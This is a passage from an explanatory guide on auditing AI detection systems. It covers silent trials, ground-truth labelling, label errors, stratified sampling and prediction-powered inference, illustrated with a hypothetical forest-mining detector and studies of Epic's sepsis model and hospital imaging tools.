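A much better documented case is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although very little independent evidence was public.

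In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

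Wong and colleagues also counted alerts at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 12 per cent involved sepsis. That low precision alone might have been tolerable, as it is for the forest agency's drone flights, but the model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of only 33 per cent. They then examined what the alerts added to ordinary care. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis, about 7 per cent, received an alert and had not already been given timely antibiotics by their doctors.

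Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. This is a fair objection to the alert counts, because another threshold would have changed them, but it doesn't apply to the AUC, which covers all thresholds. A better objection is that Wong and colleagues used different criteria for sepsis from Epic's, so part of the gap may come from disagreement about which patients had sepsis and when it began. The study can't separate this from differences between the patients. Whatever the cause of the gap, the result is still bad news for a hospital that uses the Michigan criteria.

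In a later randomised trial, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's sepsis warning in an Ohio emergency department (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*). Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the warning and 3.0 hours when they did not. A model that ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital may still help in one department where staff are ready to act on its warnings.

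*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested the model again at Michigan, on about 77,000 patients. The model's scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis ranked patients correctly 62 per cent of the time. Its scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture did so 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The model seems to have been partly picking up the doctors' own suspicions, which appear in the records as orders for tests and drugs.

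Epic has since revised the model. According to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, STAT, 2022), the company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The Michigan figures therefore can't establish whether the newer version works well. Local training should reduce the effects of distribution shift, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

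### Running the system silently

The agency still needs results from its own forest. Britain's College of Policing likewise requires police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much the tool has already been tested. After tests on stored data, it advises a trial on live data with a small group of users, as long as the outputs have no effect on the public. The force must lock the model first, because if the model kept changing during the trial, it would be unclear which version the results describe. Developers can keep improving a copy, but that copy then needs its own trial.

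A silent trial is stricter, because the people doing the existing work don't see the outputs. In the forest, the system would receive the live images and log each alert with its time, score and tile, while the patrols carried on as before. If the patrols saw the alerts, they would go to the flagged tiles and find pits there, and they would be even less likely to find the pits the system had missed. Their records would then no longer be an independent check.

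Some results come quickly. The agency can count alerts without checking them on the ground, so if the first month brings 3,000 where the supplier's figures imply about 1,200, the agency already knows that the system exceeds its limit at that threshold. The log also shows how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system stops working.

Error rates take more effort to measure. If patrols find 100 pits in a month and the system flagged 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90 per cent for the pits that patrols find. But patrols mostly travel by road and river, and the system may do worse on pits deep in the forest that neither has found. A separate team therefore has to check a sample of tiles, with and without alerts, that is large enough for the precision the agency needs. The pits that the system found and the patrols missed should be counted separately, like the 183 patients in Michigan,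 because they are what the agency would gain from using the system.

Withholding alerts from staff during a silent trial can be hard to justify when an alert is serious. A hospital would not want to discover later that the system had correctly flagged a dying patient and no one was told. The trial plan can name someone outside the usual team to review the gravest alerts, pass on those that need action, and record which ones were passed on so that the analysts can treat those cases separately.

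Even a good silent trial doesn't test what staff will do when they see the alerts. It also doesn't test how the miners will respond, because they have no reason to hide from a system that never leads to a visit. The first months of real use may therefore go worse than the trial.

### A short trial or a long one

A longer trial covers more conditions, but the agency loses the benefit of a good system while it waits. With the invented costs used earlier, the patrols leave €1 million of damage a month, and the system would cost €400,000 a month in damage and wasted flights. If the supplier's figures hold, each month of silent trial therefore costs €600,000. If the system instead finds only 40 per cent of the pits in this forest, it would cost about €1.4 million a month, €400,000 more than the patrols. Without a trial, the agency might take a year to notice, which would waste €4.8 million.

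A three-month trial costs €1.8 million if the system is good and saves €4.8 million if it is bad, so it is worth running unless the agency is more than about 73 per cent sure that the system is good. A full-year trial costs €7.2 million if the system is good, which lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. These sums favour a short trial for a system with decent evidence behind it. But they assume that the trial would expose the fault, and a three-month trial in dry weather would miss a fault that appears only in rain.

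Seasons are predictable, so the agency can start the trial shortly before the rains and cover part of both the dry and wet seasons. Irregular events are harder to include. If a severe flood comes once a year on average, at random, a one-month trial has about an 8 per cent chance of including one, a three-month trial 22 per cent and a full year only 63 per cent. Waiting for such events is rarely practical, so the agency can instead run the locked model on stored images of past floods, if it has reliable records of where the pits were and the supplier didn't use those images for training. It should process the old images in the same way as the new ones, or the test will also measure the difference in processing.

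The agency can approve the system for some conditions before others. It could replace the dry-season patrols after a successful three-month trial, and keep patrols going through the rains while the system runs silently for longer. The audit record would list floods, smoke and any other conditions that neither the trial nor the stored images covered, and the agency would resume patrols whenever one occurred.

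## Establishing ground truth

During the silent trial, a separate team checks a sample of tiles to find out which contained a pit when the satellite passed over. Its findings are the ground truth, the best available record of what was there. The auditor calculates every error rate by comparing the system's outputs with this record, but the record can contain errors too. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, calls perfect ground truth a myth in most cases, and estimates from earlier studies that reference data for satellite maps could often have up to 30 per cent of their labels wrong.

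### Sources of ground truth

The agency can visit the site, use a better or different sensor, wait for later events, stage an event itself, or ask experts to judge the images.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical error | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High for each site | Days or weeks | Wrong position, or the site has changed | The object stays put and people can reach it safely |
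| Better or different sensor | Moderate | Hours to weeks | Gaps of its own, or a different moment | The area is large or remote |
| Later outcome | Low if someone already records it | Months or years | Lost records, or treatment that changes the outcome | The output is a diagnosis or forecast |
| Staged event | High | Planning time | Tidier than real events | Real events are rare, or misses are hard to find |
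| Expert labels | Moderate | Days | Disagreement, or a shared mistake | There are many images and no better record |

A visit is the best evidence about a pit, because someone on site is unlikely to confuse it with a pond. But fieldwork is expensive, and *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) points out that having few true observations makes estimates more uncertain. Field records also contain errors. *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026) warns that handheld instruments can record the wrong position, and that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. Even weighing the harvest from a small plot captures only part of the variation in yield across a field. To allow for small position errors, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) suggests using the most common class in the three-by-three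 block of pixels around each point. The auditor should choose such a rule before the comparison, because a lenient rule can count wrong classifications as correct.

Analysts often check results against sharper images instead of visiting the site. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (2019) reports that mapmakers generally regard interpretation by a group of experts who know the region as the gold standard for large areas. A different kind of sensor gives more independent evidence but also has gaps. *There Are No Data Like More Data* (2023) reports that ship-detection datasets usually take their labels from ships' AIS broadcasts. Most industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked, so a detector that correctly found them could appear to produce thousands of false positives.

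In medicine, what happens to the patient later can show whether a diagnosis was right. But *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that a clinic may take a patient's failure to return as a sign that the diagnosis was correct, when she actually got worse and went elsewhere. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false, as when a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well.

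Staging an event is useful when real ones are rare. In November 1999 Israeli seismologists set off three explosions in the Dead Sea, the largest using about five tonnes of explosive, to calibrate stations that monitor for nuclear tests. They knew exactly when and where each explosion happened, which is rarely possible with an earthquake. The forest agency could dig a few pits on land it already plans to clear, and it would know which ones the system missed. But these pits would probably be neater than the miners' and easier to see.

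Expert labels are often the only affordable option for thousands of images, but experts disagree more than one might expect. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* cites a study of Antarctic ice shelves in which experts agreed on 78 per cent of ponded water and 71 per cent of slush. In a patchy Amazon landscape, the overall agreement rate of 86 per cent obscured the difference between primary forest, at 92 per cent, and regrowing forest, at only 49 per cent.

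### How a comparison can flatter the system

Experts who label the same images that the AI analysed may make the same mistakes. If a shadow hides a pit, both may miss it, and the comparison then counts the AI's miss as correct. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated an extreme case. The classifier was no better than a coin toss, the labels were 30 per cent wrong, and the classifier repeated all the labelling errors. If the feature is present in half the items, this classifier appears to be right 80 per cent of the time, because it agrees with the labels on the 50 per cent it got right and the 30 per cent they both got wrong. Sharper images help, but experts may still make some of the same mistakes as the AI. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* advises choosing interpreters who are independent of the mapmakers and don't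 know what the map shows at each point.

Labels can also be misleading if they were collected at a different time from the data. Suppose the team visits a month after the satellite passed and finds 200 pits, 20 of which miners dug in the meantime. A system that found every pit in the image would appear to have missed a tenth of them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of medical methods, therefore advises carrying out the test and the reference check at nearly the same time. Old labels may also be less reliable than new ones where the people making them have improved. *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data* (Boman, 2023) notes that radiologists, for example, have become better at reading scans.

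Dropping the cases that experts disagree about makes the test easier. Suppose two interpreters agree on 150 of 200 pits and disagree about the other 50, which later visits confirm are pits. The system finds 144 of the 150 agreed pits and 26 of the 50 disputed ones. Its sensitivity is 85 per cent on all the pits, but 96 per cent if the auditor leaves out the disputed ones. Auditors should keep disputed cases, send them for a better check where possible, and report their results separately.

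The most common mistake in everyday use is to record the truth only for cases that raised an alert. If drones visit only the tiles with alerts, the agency's records will never contain a miss, and sensitivity will appear to be 100 per cent. Statisticians call this verification bias. Someone also has to check tiles without alerts, preferably in the same way. If interpreters check those tiles on a screen instead, they are likely to overlook the same faint pits that the system missed, and sensitivity will still look too high.

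### Hospital tools judged against expert labels

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how managers at a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. Over 11 months in 2019, they observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and followed 23 managers, all medically trained and most still reading scans. The managers began with the developers' published scores, then ran small pilots comparing each tool with labels from the hospital's own experts. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and most are AUCs.

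| Tool | Developer's score | Developer's ground truth | Ground truth in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, then revised by a specialist | One senior specialist |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One radiologist |
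| Breast lumps on ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |

None of the tools met expectations in its pilot. The brain tool's outline included "half the scalp", in one manager's words, and left out important parts of the tumour. The managers then found faults in their own expert's outline too. It met the hospital's standard protocol, but they began to doubt the protocol. For bone age, radiologists use different atlases and methods, and the managers realised they didn't know how often their own experts agreed.

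Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem as a difference between "know-what", the answer an expert records, and "know-how", the way experts reach an answer in practice. A label might be only "malignant", but a radiologist would normally compare earlier scans, consider the patient's age and family history, and perhaps order an ultrasound or a biopsy before deciding. The experts in the mammography tool's test had no earlier images, because its developers wanted people and machine to work from the same input. The managers would have regarded skipping those images in real practice as malpractice. Beating experts in this test therefore doesn't show that the tool would beat them in their normal work.

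The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the tool's ground truth, while the 2023 article describes labels from a panel that saw one mammogram per case. If the labels came from biopsies, the test's main flaw was that it understated how well the experts would normally do. If they came from the panel, the labels were also weak.

The hospital went ahead with three of the tools despite poor pilot results. Managers could tolerate errors in the chest tool because it only moved urgent scans up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every scan. They thought the brain and bone-age tools might improve on existing methods they considered poor. The future of the two breast tools was less certain, partly because it can take at least a year to discover a cancer missed on a scan that looked clear.

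The study covers one hospital and tools from 2019, and gives no accuracy scores for the pilots, so it can't show how far performance fell. Since most pilots relied on one or two experts, the hospital's labels may also have caused some of the disappointment. But the problem with the labels would remain even with much better models. In the forest audit, interpreters should be able to look at last month's image, mining licences and mud in the river downstream, as they would in their normal work, as long as they can't see the AI's answer.

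### Agreement between labellers

Auditors often have two people label the same items and report how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when most tiles are empty, since two people who nearly always answer "no pit" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

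Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two interpreters label 1,000 tiles chosen to include many possible pits.

| | B marks a pit | B marks no pit |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks a pit** | 80 | 20 |
| **A marks no pit** | 40 | 860 |

A and B agree on 940 of the 1,000 tiles, or 94 per cent. A marks 10 per cent of the tiles as pits and B marks 12 per cent. By chance, they would both mark a pit on 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 per cent, of tiles and both mark no pit on 0.90 × 0.88, or 79.2 per cent. Expected agreement is therefore 80.4 per cent, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69.

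Kappa also depends on how common pits are. If the two interpreters had agreed on pits in only 10 tiles, each had marked another 30 alone, and both had left the remaining 930 unmarked, they would still agree on 94 per cent of tiles, but kappa would be only 0.22. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table as well as the kappa.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. Two interpreters who learned from the same handbook may both mark every fish pond as a pit, giving a kappa of 1 despite many wrong labels. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one person must be wrong each time. In the table, A and B disagree on 60 tiles, so they made at least 60 errors between them. Their average error rate is therefore at least 3 per cent and could be much higher.

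### How label errors change the results

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are real. Experts correctly mark 90 of them but wrongly mark 45 of the other 900, for a total of 135. A perfect detector reports exactly the 100 real items. When the auditor compares its reports with the experts' labels, the detector appears to find only 90 of 135 items, a sensitivity of 67 per cent. Ten of its 100 reports look false, so its precision appears to be 90 per cent.

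Scored against these labels, a second detector that copied the experts exactly would get 100 per cent on both measures and beat the perfect detector. In reality, it would find 90 of the 100 real items, and 45 of its 135 reports would be false. A supplier that trains a model on one set of expert labels and tests it on more labels from the same experts rewards it for this copying.

Boman describes a pilot study in which some of the ground-truth labels were wrong. An algorithm outlined tumours in the adrenal glands, and researchers compared its outlines with those made by radiologists. The median overlap score was 0.89 out of 1, but several scans scored zero. Another radiologist reviewed those scans and found that the algorithm had done better than the ground truth in some of them, mainly because the labelling software had mixed up the left and right glands.

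Label errors can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending largely on whether the system makes the same errors. In scenarios from *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, labels with a 10 per cent error rate understated sensitivity by 18.5 per cent when their errors were independent of the system's. When the system and the labels tended to be wrong about the same places, the same error rate overstated sensitivity by 12.3 per cent.

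Even very good labels can be inadequate for rare objects. If interpreters label the whole forest, find 180 of the 200 pits, and wrongly mark only 0.5 per cent of the 99,800 empty tiles, they still add 499 false pits. Judged against those labels, a perfect system would appear to find only 180 of 679 pits, or about 27 per cent. Sending a drone to all 679 marked tiles would remove the false pits at a cost of about €136,000, but the agency would still have to look elsewhere for the 20 pits that the interpreters missed.

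### Correcting for label errors

If the auditor knows how often the experts are wrong, simple algebra can correct the results. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested a correction by Staquet and colleagues, which can be written as:

corrected sensitivity = (reports that experts confirm − f × all reports) ÷ (items that experts mark − f × all items)

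Here f is the share of unreal items that experts wrongly mark as real, which is 45 of 900, or 5 per cent, in the example. If none of the 1,000 items were real, the experts would still mark about 50. Subtracting those from the 135 they actually marked leaves 85. They would also mark about five of the detector's 100 reports if none were real, and subtracting those from the 90 they actually confirmed leaves 85. Dividing 85 by 85 gives the correct sensitivity of 100 per cent.

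The correction assumes that the auditor knows f and that the experts' errors are independent of the system's. Small mistakes in f can change the result greatly. If the auditor set f at 4 per cent, the corrected sensitivity would be about 91 per cent. At 6 per cent it would be 112 per cent, which is impossible. In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the method worked well when the errors were independent but failed when they were clearly related. It could also give impossible results when the base rate was below 10 per cent, and pits occur on only 0.2 per cent of the forest's tiles.

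The correction can still make a large difference where its assumptions hold. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a cell test for precancerous changes in 261 patients with HIV, treating biopsy as an imperfect reference. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65 to 89 per cent, whereas Brenner's formula lowered it to 50 per cent. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* argues, however, that this comparison may rest on a misreading of Brenner's equations. An auditor who uses a correction should therefore also report the uncorrected result and try several plausible values for the experts' error rates.

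The best way to learn those rates is to check a random sample of the experts' labels against a more reliable source. For instance, a field team could visit some of the tiles that interpreters marked as pits and some that they marked as empty. The agency would still rely on the interpreters' labels for most tiles, but it would have measured their error rates in its own forest.

Other methods combine several imperfect tests. A composite standard uses a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise keeping the test under evaluation out of the rule, because otherwise it helps decide whether its own results are correct. This problem arises in *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, which counted patients with negative microscopy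 as infected if at least two of the three tests under evaluation were positive.

Latent class analysis estimates each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests, without knowing the truth. It usually needs at least three tests and assumptions about which of them share errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions can fit the same data well and still give different error rates. Running three vision models on the same satellite image is a poor way to get three independent tests, since a cloud shadow may cause errors in all three.

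Rechecking only the cases where the system and the experts disagree helps find bad labels, as the adrenal study shows. But it biases the accuracy estimate, because each correction turns an apparent error by the system into a success, while mistakes the experts shared with the system still count as correct. An auditor who wants to rescore the system also has to recheck a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

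### When no ground truth is available

Sometimes the team can't establish the truth for every case in time, perhaps because armed miners control an area or clouds covered it for weeks. The auditor can still calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose the team confirms 80 pits, of which the system found 70, but can't determine whether another 20 tiles contain pits. The system raised alerts on 12 of those tiles and not on the other eight. In the worst case, all 12 alerts are false and the other eight tiles each contain a pit, so sensitivity is 70 out of 88, or just under 80 per cent. In the best case, all 12 alerts are right and the other eight tiles are empty, so sensitivity is 82 out of 92, or 89 per cent.

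The agency requires at least 80 per cent, so the worst case narrowly fails. Confirming that one of the eight silent tiles is empty would raise it to 70 out of 87, which passes. The agency can therefore use the bounds to decide where one more flight would be most useful. If the bounds were 40 and 95 per cent, the auditor would have to report that it was still unclear whether the system was good enough.

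Comparing two independent sources also gives an estimate of how many objects both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. In the silent-trial example, the system flagged 90 of the 100 pits that patrols found. Suppose drones confirm a total of 180 of the system's finds. If the system finds the same 90 per cent of all pits, the forest contains 180 ÷ 0.9, or 200. The two lists contain 190 different pits, so both sources missed about 10. But if patrols and the system both tend to find large pits near rivers, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate of missed pits will be too low. Aerial surveys of a few remote areas would help to test for this.

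If the remaining uncertainty is too large, the agency can limit how people use the outputs. It could use alerts to choose where to send drones, since each flight checks the alert, but not to declare an area free of mining or to cancel patrols there. Similarly, the hospital's chest tool could change the order in which radiologists read the scans but couldn't remove any from the queue. Some claims, such as what a ship's captain intended, may never have a usable ground truth, and a report should then describe the observed movements without stating a motive as fact. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* recommends that medical studies state when their reference test is imperfect and how they dealt with its limitations. The audit record should include the same information about its own ground truth and list the uses that the agency has ruled out until it has better evidence.

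## Sampling outputs and estimating error rates

A field team can't check 100,000 tiles a month, so the auditor must estimate the system's error rates from a sample. The auditor first defines the population that the error rates will describe. For the forest agency, that is every tile the system processed in one month of the silent trial, using one version of the model and one threshold. If the system skipped tiles because of cloud, the auditor either counts them as silent tiles or states that the results exclude them.

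The auditor then divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Here one group contains the 1,178 tiles with alerts and the other the 98,822 without. The field team finds out which sampled tiles contained a pit, without knowing which had alerts. The auditor then weights the results to allow for the different sampling rates and works out how uncertain they are.

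*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) sets two conditions for a probability sample. The auditor must know each sampled tile's chance of selection, and every tile in the population must have some chance. A team that swaps a remote tile for one beside the road breaks these conditions. If the team can't reach part of the forest, the auditor should report how large that part is, because the results don't cover it.

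### How many tiles to check

A plain random sample of 2,300 tiles from the whole forest would contain only about 27 alerts and five pits. The agency instead checks 300 alerts and 2,000 silent tiles. The figure of 300 comes from a standard formula:

number of checks = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the rate the auditor expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With an expected precision of 15 per cent and a margin of 4 percentage points, the formula gives 306. The formula does not include the size of the forest. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), the current guidelines of the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, explains that the margin depends on how many units people check and hardly at all on what share of the map those units make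 up.

To estimate the total number of pits as precisely as possible, the auditor would sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is now the share of the group's tiles that contain a pit. With the supplier's figures, about 530 of the 2,300 checks would go to alerts and 1,770 to silent tiles, fairly close to the agency's split. But if a small pilot finds no pits among the silent tiles, p is zero and the formula assigns them no checks, so Tyukavina and colleagues advise using a small assumed rate instead of zero.

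The weights matter because the agency checks about one alert in four but only one silent tile in 49. Suppose the team finds pits in 46 of the sampled alerts and in one of the sampled silent tiles. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 46 out of 47, or 98 per cent. But the 46 alerts represent about 181 correct alerts in the whole forest, and the one miss represents about 49 misses. The weighted sensitivity is therefore 181 out of 230, or 79 per cent, which is below the agency's minimum of 80. An auditor should ask how many tiles each of a supplier's error counts represents.

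### When the sample contains no misses

In the agency's audit, the team finds pits in 46 of the 300 alerts and in none of the 2,000 silent tiles. Precision is therefore about 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 20 per cent, which agrees with the supplier's figures. If the auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Checking only the alerts would have given the team no information about misses.

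The system may still miss some pits even though the auditor found none in 2,000 random silent tiles. If a share m of the silent tiles contain a pit, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 includes none of them is (1 − m)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is 0.15 per cent, so the auditor takes 0.15 per cent as the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same bound. At that rate, the system would have missed about 148 pits across all 98,822 silent tiles. It found about 181, so its sensitivity could be as low as 181 out of 329, or 55 per cent. That figure would be lower still if the true precision were near the bottom of its own interval.

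Tyukavina and colleagues also warn that finding no errors in a small sample does not prove that the map has none. They use a different type of interval, so their upper bound after 100 checks without an error is 2.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent from the approximation. If the objects being mapped are rare, an error rate within either bound could still mean that many of them were missed.

The sample was unlikely to settle the question. If the system really misses 20 pits, only about one silent tile in 4,900 contains one, and a random sample of 2,000 will include none about two times in three. A single miss would have lowered the estimated sensitivity from 100 to 79 per cent, so whether the system met the limit would have depended on one tile. To show a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent by this method, the team would have to check about 6,600 silent tiles and find no pits. At €200 a flight,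 that would cost about €1.3 million, and a system that misses only 20 pits would still have only about a one-in-four chance of passing.

Specificity is much easier to estimate. It is about 99 per cent whether there are no misses or 148, because nearly all silent tiles are empty either way.

Grouping the tiles the AI did not flag by risk can make the sample more informative. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest sampling a buffer around mapped forest loss as a separate group, because maps tend to miss loss near those edges. In their example from Nepal, interpreters checked 100 pixels in each of six groups. They found real forest loss in 85 of the pixels mapped as loss, five in a one-pixel buffer around mapped changes, and two in the outer part of the stable forest. Weighted by area, the results put forest loss at 2.9 per cent of the country, compared with 1.6 per cent on the map, and indicated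 that the map had found slightly less than half of the loss.

The Nepal sample also shows why an auditor can't skip the low-risk areas. Nearly half the country was in the group mapped as stable non-forest, where interpreters found loss in one of the 100 pixels they checked. That pixel alone contributed about 16 per cent of the national estimate. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another, was about 21 per cent of the estimate. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take 879 more checks, over half of them in that group. Similarly, the forest agency could concentrate its checks around rivers and existing alerts, but it would still need a good number in the interior.

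### Testing the system on known events

The agency can learn more about sensitivity from pits it already knows about. Suppose it has records of 50 pits that were open when the satellite passed, and the system raised alerts on 45 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, with an interval of about 79 to 96 per cent. These 50 cases are far more informative than the 2,000 random silent tiles because every one contains a pit. For rare events, collecting real examples is usually better than searching at random for misses.

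The lower end of the interval is still just under the agency's limit. If the system found 90 of 100 known pits, the interval would be about 83 to 94 per cent, so testing another 50 pits could show whether the system meets the limit. These intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the usual plus-or-minus formula when samples are small or rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The result applies to the whole forest only if the known pits resemble the unknown ones. Often they don't, because patrols favour rivers and staged pits may be unusually neat. Pits that the agency knows about only from the system's earlier alerts are no use, since the system has already found them.

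Suppose the system found 39 of the 40 known pits near rivers and six of the ten known pits in the interior. If half of all the pits in the forest are in the interior, the expected sensitivity is the average of 97.5 and 60 per cent, or about 79 per cent. This correction helps only if the agency knows roughly where pits occur, and ten interior pits are too few for a reliable estimate. It would be better to choose some areas at random, search them thoroughly by drone, and test the system on every pit found there.

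Known pits also can't be used to measure false alerts, so the agency still needs the random sample of alerts to estimate precision. The sample of data without alerts is also still useful, because it might contain a kind of pit that nobody had on record.

### Correcting a measured area

Some outputs are measurements, such as the area of forest cleared in a year. The obvious method is to add up the cleared pixels on the map, but this includes false detections and leaves out misses. Consider a map that shows 1,000 hectares of clearing in a region of 100,000 hectares. Checks at random points show that 80 per cent of the mapped clearing is real, and that people also cleared 0.5 per cent of the other 99,000 hectares. The estimated area is 800 plus 495, or 1,295 hectares. The general formula adds up the groups:

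estimated area = sum of (area of each group × share of its checked points that were really cleared)

An error rate of half a per cent outside the mapped clearings matters here because it applies to an area 99 times as large as the mapped clearing. If the team checked 100 points inside the mapped clearings and 1,000 outside, the 95 per cent margin would be about 440 hectares either way. Nearly all of that margin comes from the five cleared points found outside, so checking more points inside would barely reduce it.

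The interval runs from about 855 to 1,735 hectares and includes the 1,000 shown on the map, so the sample doesn't prove that the map's total is too low. But 1,295 is the better estimate, because the map's false detections and misses are unlikely to cancel out. In a similar hypothetical example from Olofsson and colleagues, the map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation and the corrected estimate is 21,158, give or take 6,158. About 88 per cent of the mapped deforestation is real, with a margin of 7 points, but the map detects only about 75 per cent of the real deforestation, with a margin of 21 points.

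Many papers call the result an error-adjusted area. Tyukavina and colleagues now prefer "sample-based", because the estimate comes from the reference labels and the map only supplies the groups. An auditor could estimate the area from a random sample without any map, but would normally need more checks to reach the same margin of error. The calculation assumes that the labels are correct, so the kinds of label errors described earlier can bias the total.

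### Prediction-powered inference

Other methods make fuller use of the AI's outputs. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a study that used high-resolution images to measure land cover in sample blocks, then combined the results with a coarser map of the whole area. Adding the map reduced the standard error from 9.1 to 5.1 per cent for tree cover loss in Peru, and from 9.0 to 3.6 per cent for wheat in Pakistan's Punjab. Reaching 3.6 per cent without the map would have required about six times as many blocks.

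Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies much the same idea to AI outputs of any kind. To estimate an average, it adds a correction to the AI's own figure:

PPI estimate = average AI output for all units + average of (true value − AI output) for the checked units

Suppose a model estimates tree cover in all 100,000 tiles, and its estimates average 70 per cent. A team measures 400 random tiles and finds that true cover averages 4 percentage points lower than the model's estimates for those tiles. The PPI estimate is 70 minus 4, or 66 per cent. The area calculation above has the same form. It starts with the 1,000 hectares on the map, adds the 495 missed and subtracts the 200 wrongly mapped.

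The gain in precision depends on how much the model's errors vary. If true tree cover has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 400 measurements alone give a standard error of 20 ÷ √400, or 1 point. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, PPI gives a standard error of about 0.4. Without the model, the team would have to measure 2,500 tiles for the same precision. The correction removes any constant error, such as estimates that are always 10 points too high. But a model whose errors vary widely could make the estimate less precise than the measurements alone.

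PPI in this simple form assumes that the checked units are a random sample of everything the estimate covers. If some units were more likely to be selected and the auditor knows the selection probabilities, weights can correct for this. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that the weighted correction is then unbiased even when the model makes similar errors in neighbouring places. If labels were collected unevenly and nobody knows the probabilities, a bias can remain that the confidence interval doesn't account for. Collecting more labels in the same way may then only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

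Field teams often collect labels unevenly. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, a Microsoft technical report, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether PPI could correct for this. They scored models by macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and averages the classes to give a score from 0 to 1. They could calculate the true score because they used five regions of Slovenia, Germany and France where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every declared parcel. They then simulated the habits of field teams, such as avoiding small fields or steep slopes, and drew 1,000 labels each time. Testing the models on held-back labels from the same simulated fieldwork overstated the score by up to 0.20.

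Their version of PPI gives more weight to labels from conditions that field teams tend to neglect. A separate model estimates from satellite data how likely a team was to label each parcel. In one simulation in the Vaucluse, in southern France, the true score was 0.769. The ordinary test estimated it at 0.903 and PPI at 0.775. Under the most misleading collection habit in each region, the largest average error was 0.07 for PPI and 0.18 for a test that separated the training and test labels into different 5-kilometre blocks. A simpler method with the same weights did almost as well as PPI, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

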